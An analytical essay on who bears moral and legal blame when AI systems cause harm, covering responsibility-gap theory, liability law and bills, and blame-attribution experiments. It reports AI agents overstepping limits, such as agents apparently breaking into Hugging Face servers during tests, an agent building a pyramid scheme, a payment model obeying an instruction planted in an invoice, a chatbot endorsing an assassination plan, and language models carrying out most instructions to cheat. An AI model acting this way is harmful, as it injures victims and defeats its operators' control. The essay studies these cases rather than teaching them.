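The kinds of misuse OpenAI lists bear differently on blame. If the use was unforeseeable, OpenAI may have the excuse of ignorance. But "unauthorized" means only that a rule forbade the use, and a company can easily foresee that people will break its rules. A pool owner who puts up a sign forbidding children to enter should still expect that some will, and may need a fence. OpenAI could have foreseen that some teenagers in distress would confide in a chatbot that talks about almost anything. If the complaint is right about the 200 flags, OpenAI's system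 had also detected the danger in this case. Whether that makes anyone culpable depends on what the flags were supposed to trigger and whether any person saw them.

Even if Adam broke the terms of use, it would be a mistake to shift blame from OpenAI to him. He was a child in crisis, and the harm was to himself. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the legal question of what caused his death, but a company that knew about them would have had more reason to be careful.

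OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court has combined several similar cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, with more to come. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were pursuing their claims in a San Francisco courtroom and were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### When either could have prevented it, and when neither could

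When several parties contribute to a harm, each may truthfully say that it could not have prevented the harm.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, study a strict version of the control condition. On their test, a party is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had some action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone else did. For two parties who choose at the same time, we can write this as

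R₁ = ¬γ(a, b) ∧ ∃a′ ∀b′ γ(a′, b′)

where *a* and *b* are what the parties actually did and γ means that the outcome is acceptable. The formula says that the outcome was bad, and that the first party had an alternative, *a′*, that would have made it acceptable whatever the second party chose.

In their example, 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river. Two factories, North and South, each dump all the pollutant they have without knowing what the other will do.

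| North dumps | South dumps | Who could have saved the fish alone? | Who is responsible on this test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Either | Both |
| 20 kg | 10 kg | North | North |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither | Nobody |

The last row is odd because the factories behaved worse than in the first row, yet the test clears them both. Each can say that the fish would have died anyway.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose Firm A could have caught C's instruction with its own filter, and Firm B could have exposed the fraud by phoning the supplier. If neither did so, both are responsible, because each could have prevented the theft alone. Now suppose the only protection requires Firm A's software to label text from outsiders and Firm B's payment system to block payments based on labelled text. If neither firm built its part, neither could have stopped the theft alone, so the test makes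 neither responsible.

Making the parties act in turn sometimes helps, because the later ones know what the earlier ones did, but it doesn't always. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov give the example of American states where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. The governor cannot overrule the board if it refuses, and may still refuse if it agrees. So when the board refuses and an innocent prisoner dies, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed his survival.

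Jiang and Naumov respond to the gap by asking who is responsible for it. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the power to save the prisoner, and would have been responsible for refusing. The board is therefore "second-order" responsible, because it could have ensured that somebody was responsible and did not. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what came before, some party is always responsible at one of the first *n* levels. But second-order responsibility seems a roundabout way to criticise a board that sent an innocent man to his death.

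A more direct reply is that the test is too strict. Suppose a beam has fallen on a man, and two passers-by could lift it only together, but both walk on. Neither could have guaranteed his rescue, since the other might have refused to help, but surely both are to blame. Each could have started lifting or called the other over. If one had tried and the other had refused, only the one who refused would be to blame.

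We can express this in several ways. We can hold the two of them responsible as a group, since together they could have saved him. We can blame each of them for not trying to coordinate. Or we can use another test that Jiang and Naumov mention, under which a party is responsible if what it did guaranteed the bad outcome. The board's refusal guaranteed the execution, and a refusal by the governor would have done the same. Similarly, Firm A's failure to build the labels guaranteed that the two-part protection would fail, whatever Firm B did.

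Of these, blame for not coordinating seems the most useful for judging the two firms, because it depends on what each knew. If both knew that the protection needed two halves, each should have raised it with the other. If only Firm A knew, it should have told Firm B. If neither had any reason to know that such protection was possible, neither was at fault for not building it, and the test correctly cleared them, though for the wrong reason.

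The test can also pick out the wrong person. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's model of the accident, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did, while the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. Under the test, then, the uncle is responsible and the driver is not. But the uncle was trying to obey the law, and the driver may have been following too closely. The test measures control at one moment, but blame also depends on what people knew and what they had done earlier.

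### A malicious C and an innocent C

In the original invoice case, C is fully to blame for the theft, and Firms A and B can be blamed only for carelessness. Suppose Firm A measured how often the model obeyed planted instructions and warned Firm B, but Firm B still let the model pay unlimited sums to new accounts because checks would have cost too much. Then Firm B was reckless, and Firm A probably did enough. If Firm A had measured this but not warned Firm B, Firm A would bear most of the blame for carelessness, though Firm B should still have known that invoices sometimes come from criminals.

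Now suppose C is an honest bookkeeper at one of the suppliers, who writes on an invoice, "Please send all payments to the account below from now on." C means only the payments owed to that supplier. The model takes the sentence to cover everyone Firm B owes, and sends the money owed to thirty other suppliers to C's employer.

C is not culpable. The sentence was ordinary, a human clerk would have understood it, and C had no reason to expect the model to misunderstand it. C's employer would normally be liable to return the money, even without being to blame. If C noticed the extra payments and said nothing, C would be to blame for staying silent, but not for the original mistake.

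| What the firms did | Malicious C | Innocent C |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A hid a failure it knew about, and Firm B took reasonable care | C and Firm A | Firm A |
| Firm A gave a proper warning, and Firm B ignored it | C and Firm B | Firm B |
| Both firms were careless | C and both firms | Both firms |
| Both firms took reasonable care | C | Nobody |

Only the last case with an innocent C leaves nobody to blame. A human clerk who paid thirty suppliers' money to a single company because of that sentence would deserve some blame for carelessness, so this fits the definition of a responsibility gap. But it is hard for Firm B to be blameless, because a firm that lets a model redirect thirty suppliers' payments without a check has not taken reasonable care. If Firm B had used the £5,000 daily limit on payments to new accounts, the model could still have made the mistake, but most of the money would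 not have been sent.

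## Can a company escape the law by saying that the AI acted on its own?

A company that blames its AI is more likely to avoid a criminal conviction than to avoid paying compensation. To convict someone of a serious crime, prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty mind, such as intention or recklessness, as well as a harmful act. Someone suing for compensation usually has to prove only carelessness, and sometimes not even that.

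In the invoice case, the supplier can demand its money from Firm B without showing that anyone was at fault, because Firm B owed the money and the supplier never received it. Air Canada and Google also lost in civil proceedings, though not because a particular employee had done wrong. But a prosecutor who charged Firm B with theft would fail, because nobody there meant to take anything.

C could be guilty of fraud. Arguing that nobody can deceive a machine would not help C, because English law has covered false statements to machines since 2006. Criminal law is harder to apply when no human wanted the crime.

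### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. It requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent breaks into a computer system on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

One of several offences in the Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Another applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Both offences require the access to be intentional, but recklessness is enough for the damage. Similarly, we might hold a burglar responsible for a vase he broke carelessly, but he is only a burglar if he meant to enter.

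A human employee who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would probably have committed the first offence. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Even if the staff who restarted the tests were reckless about whether a break-in would happen, these offences don't cover that kind of recklessness.

Some of the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds, so prosecutors might try to use the agents' apparent intentions. American federal courts treat an employee's crime as the employer's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the employer. But a model is not an employee, and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company.

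The company's position would be much worse if its staff knew what was happening. If engineers had watched the agents enter Hugging Face's servers and let them carry on, a prosecutor could argue that the engineers had adopted the intrusion as their own act.

Suing under the Act is not much easier. Victims can sue only someone who has violated it, so they also face the problem of proving intent. The Act also excludes claims for negligent design of software. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably do better to sue for ordinary negligence.

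According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that present law might leave nobody liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, but that victims and regulators could still bring civil claims. They could rely on state tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, or on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

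Ohm's version seems more accurate when a company was careless, but Weil's is more accurate when everyone took reasonable care, because a negligence claim would then fail too.

Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) takes the opposite view. It asks whether executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created broke the law. They probably would, but prosecuting them on that basis alone would require a new law, because existing offences depend on the executives' own intent.

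### When an AI agent hires people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers agents that commit crimes by hiring people to do the physical work. Agents can already hire people for errands through the website RentAHuman. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it creates an illegal pyramid scheme. It pays people to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user comes back weeks later and is shocked by what the agent has done.

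If a human had organised the scheme, a court could use the doctrine of innocent agency to convict the organiser and clear the hired workers who knew nothing. But an AI agent organised this one, and an AI cannot have a guilty mind in law. The user wanted to make money legally, and the developer did not intend a pyramid scheme, so the paper concludes that there may be nobody to convict. That seems right for crimes that require intent or dishonesty, although the user may have been careless to leave an agent unsupervised with his credit card for weeks.

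The law treats a user who wanted a crime differently. Someone who tells an agent to plan a bank robbery is guilty even if the agent hires the driver and rents the van. The driver may also be guilty if they suspect a robbery and avoid asking.

An agent might also go further than a criminal user intended, for example by having a guard beaten up during what was supposed to be a quiet burglary. The paper relies on a 1985 decision under which a user who foresaw the further crime as possible could be guilty of it. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, holding that foresight is only evidence of intention, so the gap in English criminal law is somewhat wider here than the paper suggests.

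An AI system can also encourage a crime without organising it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The paper argues that a person who had written the chatbot's replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail went to prison, but nobody was blamed as an accessory, so this is another partial gap.

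The paper sets out five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired workers. Of the 20 results, the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on matters such as what the party knew. These totals make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once in each scenario. One party's innocence also doesn't leave a gap if another party is guilty. If a burglar uses a hired van, the burglar is to blame even though the hire company is not. In another scenario, the user is guilty but nobody can identify them.

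The paper proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This would make convictions easier, but it could punish a worker who had no reason to suspect that the rucksack he bought was for a bomb. Duff's objection to convicting the man who thought he was carrying baking powder also applies here.

A more promising proposal comes from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A developer that had no procedure for testing its agents or responding to alerts might count as reckless even if no single employee was. This would help with the problem of many hands, if courts distinguished a bad system from a good one that failed.

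The paper rejects punishing the AI agent. If a court banned a single conversation, the user could open another, and if it banned the whole model, it would also stop copies that had done nothing wrong. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper likewise argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or legal persons such as companies, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026).

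### The view that existing law is enough

The White House wants to rely on liability law instead of writing new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. He also had AI executives sign safety commitments, which he called "morally binding".

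On 9 October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. This is a better argument for a new law than for the present one, which does not make creators liable for everything they build. Under negligence law, they have to pay only if they were careless, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product subject to stricter rules.

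Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defends existing law differently. In remarks on 25 September, described in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose", because if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions.

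That may be true of the cases Ferguson had in mind, but not of every case. OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack Hugging Face. His rule also gives an awkward result when a model receives conflicting instructions. Firm B told the model to pay suppliers, and C told it to pay a fraudster. Because the model obeyed C, the rule would make C liable, and C may never be found.

The FTC could still act against a developer that advertised its model as safe from planted instructions when it was not, because the commission generally does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Ferguson also suggested that the commission's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. These were remarks at a conference and are not binding.

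### Five attempts at a clearer answer

Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have written more specific rules, though some of these have not become law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must someone have been at fault? | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | As under existing law | The loss of one defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | A bill in the US Congress | Yes | Punishment and compensation |
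| CLAIM Act | A discussion draft in the US House | No | Compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | No, but the product must be defective | Compensation |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Yes | Would have made compensation easier to obtain |

In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in liability as of 2 December 2026, especially for model developers.

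California's AB 316 deals directly with the excuse that the AI acted on its own. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it became law in October 2025. It added a short section to the state's civil code (full text in California Civil Code, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

- Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect its surroundings.
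- Subsection (b) applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".
- Subsection (c) lets the defendant use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that some other person or entity was at fault.

In California, subsection (b) would cover Firm A because it developed the model, and Firm B because it used the model. Neither could argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. But AB 316 does not itself make either firm liable. The supplier would still need another ground for its claim, such as the older general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

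Subsection (c) also leaves room for much of Matthias's argument. Firm A can't escape liability by saying that the model acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The second argument is better because it concerns what Firm A knew and could have known. Unlike a claim about the model's autonomy, it lets a court ask whether Firm A had tested the model and whether it had seen similar failures.

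The two firms may also blame C, or each other. A jury could divide the fault among the three, but it presumably could not assign a share to the model, because that would allow the defence that subsection (b) forbids. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, since AB 316 removes the most direct defence and leaves the others available.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with hacking by AI agents. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) has the fullest description of the bill and lists three main provisions.

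- An operator, meaning someone who runs an agent, would be criminally and civilly liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

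The standard for developers is stricter because "should have known" does not require actual knowledge, so a developer could commit a crime through carelessness. The difference makes sense because a developer can test what its agent can do, while an operator often has to rely on what the developer says. Still, criminal laws rarely punish carelessness alone unless it was extreme or somebody died.

If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. A court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. That question is close to the moral one about the breach, and the bill would let prosecutors raise it without pretending that OpenAI had intended the attack.

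The bill also fits the partial gap better than the current Act, if judges distinguish carelessness from deliberate hacking when sentencing. Murphy said executives might go to prison. A ten-year sentence would make sense for someone who ordered an attack on a hospital, but not for someone who approved an inadequate test environment.

The bill would not help in the invoice case, because the model sent a payment without breaking into anything. It will also lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

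Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Her press release, republished by Targeted News Service, gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The "misconduct" in the title therefore does not have to be the developer's own.

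We can see what this would change with some invented numbers. One debated test says that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose Firm A's model makes five fraudulent payments a month, each of £20,000, so the expected loss is £100,000 a month. A check that costs £30,000 a month would stop nine out of ten of these payments and save £90,000, so Firm A is negligent if it doesn't use the check. A second check that costs £15,000 a month would stop nine out of ten of the remaining payments but save only £9,000, so Firm A can reasonably leave it out. The victims would still lose £10,000 a month.

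Negligence law leaves the victims to bear that £10,000 because Firm A took reasonable care, whereas a rule like the CLAIM Act would make Firm A pay it. Either rule gives Firm A a reason to buy the first check and not the second. But under the stricter rule, Firm A has to count the remaining losses as a cost of selling the model. If customers would not pay enough to cover them, it should stop selling the model for this job.

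Strict liability also spares victims from proving what happened inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when a few developers keep their design and training choices secret. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, but a small supplier may be unable to afford such a lawsuit.

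The law on dangerous animals offers a compromise. In England, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if he kept it carefully, but the keeper of a dog is usually strictly liable only if he knew that this dog was dangerous in the relevant way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests a similar law that would treat the user of an AI agent as its keeper. For a tendency that comes from training, the developer seems a better choice of keeper, because it trained the agent and often knows more about it than the user does.

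*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how a team at Harvard also compares AI systems to animals. Low-risk systems with clear owners are like Pomeranians, and high-risk ones are like pit bulls, which need closer regulation. New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, is an example of a Pomeranian. A freely copied model that nobody maintains is like a fox. Dangerous systems with no meaningful human oversight or identifiable owner are like wolves, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for them.

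The Hugging Face breach, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, is closer to a pit bull getting out of a badly fenced yard, because OpenAI owned the agents, ran them and could switch them off. Strict liability works well for pit bulls because there is an owner to pay, but it would not work for wolves, which have no owner.

**The EU Product Liability Directive.** Hennis explains that this revised directive counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable without proof of fault if a defective product causes certain kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from that date.

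Several provisions bear on the claim that an AI acted on its own.

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.
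- The company's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.
- A company can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

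The first of these provisions answers Matthias's argument as far as liability is concerned. If the robot pet that taught itself to gallop injured a child in Berlin, its manufacturer could not avoid paying just because the pet learned to gallop after leaving the factory. The defence about scientific knowledge preserves a little of his argument, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this manufacturer knew. A company that sells an AI agent today could hardly use that defence if the agent followed planted instructions, because they are a well-known problem.

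The directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It would cover the injured child but not the executive who missed a meeting because of Matthias's lift. It would not cover the stolen payment in the invoice case, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a business. Firm B would have to rely on its contract with Firm A or on national negligence law.

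The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue under national laws that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

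That presumption might have helped Firm B, depending on what the final text covered. If Firm B proved that Firm A had skipped a test it should have run, Firm A could still reply that the test would not have caught C's particular wording, but the presumption would have made Firm A prove this. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on proof still apply.

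### Payment, punishment and blame

Suppose the honest bookkeeper's sentence about the account again misdirects thirty suppliers' money, even though both firms took reasonable care. If a rule like the CLAIM Act covered the loss, Firm A would have to pay whatever the suppliers could not recover. A careless developer would have to pay the same amount, so we could not infer from the payment whether anyone was to blame.

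Punishment is more closely connected with blame than compensation is. A conviction under the Hawley–Murphy bill would require a court to find fault, so it would be some evidence of culpability. A strict criminal offence, which requires no proof of fault, would not provide that evidence and would let the state punish people who did nothing wrong. Legislators can make sure that victims receive money without convicting anyone.

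Under strict liability, the public may never learn whether anybody was to blame, a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. In a negligence case, the court has to find out what the company knew, which warnings it received and what it did about them, but under strict liability the company may pay without any such inquiry. The victim gets the money sooner as a result. American courts can reduce the drawback by awarding punitive damages, because a victim who wants them usually has to prove something worse than carelessness.

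## Whom do people blame in experiments?

Juries and voters will decide much of what happens to companies whose AI systems do harm, and they may not assign blame the way philosophers or judges think they should. Researchers study how people assign blame by giving them a short story in which an AI system is involved in some harm and asking how much blame each party deserves.

### Who chose the crime?

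*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind, each with 50 to 160 people from Britain and the United States. In the first, a user tells an AI to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it was to blame, how far it caused the loss and how far it could have foreseen the loss. They gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming the user less.

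The next two experiments varied how much the AI decided for itself, then swapped the roles of the AI and the human.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking, and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking, and the human does it | 87 | 57 |
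| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When only one party chose the crime and carried it out, participants blamed that party more. An AI that hacked on orders got 27 points less blame than one that chose to hack, while a human who hacked on orders got only 7 points less than one who chose to. So participants seem to have thought an order excuses an AI much more than it excuses a person. The comparison is imperfect because the human's orders came from an AI, which few people would feel bound to obey.

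Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less able to refuse. That may be right, but the first two rows differ in more than the AI's autonomy, because the user who orders the hacking is a criminal and the user who asks for money is not. Letting the AI also choose its own goal, in the third row, made almost no difference.

### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the user orders the hacking, and the developer released the AI to beat competitors even though testing had shown it could attack banks. In the other, the user asks only for money and leaves the AI unsupervised, and the developer never ran those tests.

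Participants judged the AI about as harshly as in the earlier stories. They judged the user less harshly, slightly so in the first version and more so in the second, even though leaving the AI unsupervised should, if anything, have made the second user look worse. This resembles the pie fallacy, but if participants were dividing a fixed amount of blame, they were dividing it only among the humans.

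Participants judged the developer who ignored the test results much like the one who never ran the tests. They might have thought that not looking for a danger is as bad as ignoring it, which is sometimes true. But the two stories also had different users, and each group had only about 80 people. If their ratings varied as much as those in the first experiment, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference. So this is weak evidence that people see no difference between recklessness and negligence.

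In the last experiment, the stories described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing as before. A defense lawyer might therefore help a user just by explaining to the jury how the software works.

### Earlier findings

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 participants about an agent that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a corporation, or an AI. Participants did not generally blame the AI more or less than the others. Lima and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found a similar result in two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions. Participants assigned AI and human agents equal blame and liability,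 but were less inclined to give the AI the job of carrying out or overseeing the task.

Later work confirms that people will blame an AI, but not that they generally blame it as much as they would a human. In the hacking stories, people blamed the AI much more or much less than the human, depending on who chose the crime.

Stuart and Kneer also found that, oddly, people blamed an AI less when a risk it took caused harm than when the risk caused none. They favour the explanation that people want to avoid responsibility gaps. Carro and Lagnado's stories all end in harm, so they don't test this effect.

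People's general beliefs about machines matter too. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues (2023) ran three studies on what makes people blame an AI, its developers and its users. They tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed, but failed. Blame depended most on whether participants thought it possible to blame a machine at all. Yet Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that participants held an AI-powered warning system partly responsible along with the driver, but not a mechanical one, although they considered both mere tools.

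The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and asked them to divide 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, participants gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. The score of 74 in the hacking story is consistent with this result, because participants in that study could give every party a high score, and the AI had chosen to commit a crime.

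Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI held it more responsible and the company less. Joo found that seeing a mind in the AI causes people to blame it more, by describing an AI to some people as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. A company that gives its chatbot a charming personality might therefore attract less blame, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### When the AI cannot take a share

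Under California's AB 316, a jury presumably cannot assign an AI a share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what jurors might do instead. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four that included a faked kidnapping and an AI that deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI, then divided it again after learning that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear any.

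At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way but disagreed about what to do with the AI's share.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
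| Third participant, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant assigned all of the AI's share of the blame to the deployer. The second increased everyone else's share proportionally, and the third shifted blame to the victim and the user.

Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That figure is a little misleading because the shares had to add up to 100%, so the victim's share could rise even if the second participant thought no worse of the victim than before. If we count only increases beyond proportional scaling, the figure is 26 out of 95 (27%).

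Even the lower figure is a reason to doubt that blame passes automatically from an exempt model to the company behind it. Many American courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a juror who excuses the model and shifts blame to the person it harmed can reduce that person's compensation.

### Their own wrongs and other people's

In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) tested whether people blame a machine more readily when they are in trouble themselves. They ran three studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had kept $8 of $10 and given a stranger $2, after an AI adviser had called this split either ethical or unethical. Participants then rated this conduct on a scale from −50 to 50.

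Participants were more lenient with themselves (−12) than with Riley (−21) when the AI had approved the split, but harsher on themselves (−18) than on Riley (−13) when it had disapproved. Dong and Bocian conclude that people use the AI's responsibility to protect their own self-image, but in this study they did not ask participants how responsible the AI was. In another study, about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian or stopped in time, participants rated how capable of thought and perception the car seemed. The average was 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning the car and 3.5 when it belonged to someone else.

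Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank team that made a mistake over loans, without being told which member was at fault. Participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and every story was about bank loans.

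The two results are compatible. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last study, participants divided responsibility on a single scale, so we can calculate the teammate's share.

| Teammate | Teammate's share if the human is "you" | Teammate's share if the human is "Jo" |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 44% | 36% |
| A colleague | 55% | 45% |

Participants blamed the AI more when they were the human involved, as Dong and Bocian would predict, but they also blamed a colleague more in that situation, by about the same amount. People seem to favour themselves whether the teammate is an AI or a colleague, and they blame an AI less than a colleague.

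This also fits the hacking stories. People blame the AI when they read that it chose the crime, but they lean towards blaming the human when it is unclear who made the mistake. That tendency could help put a clerk in a moral crumple zone, and the clerk might even accept the blame.

### Does a chance to disown an act change conduct?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do before a wrong happens, while the experiments above measure what people say about it afterwards. In their first experiment, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the results themselves, while others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

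| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results for those who did.

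A participant who turns the dial towards profit can gain from a lie without stating it. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating feel less wrong. But to the researchers' surprise, honesty also fell when participants had to spell out the false reports, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

Whether the delegate was a machine or a human also seemed to make little difference. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a language model and for a human. In a similar experiment about paying tax, people intended a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human 85%.

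Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating most.

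These results are a reason not to excuse users simply because their instructions were vague. A user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" may be innocent, but if vagueness were always an excuse, people who wanted an agent to commit a crime would have more reason to be vague. The experiments don't show how much this would change people's instructions, because nobody in them faced blame or punishment for cheating.

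### An experiment nobody seems to have run

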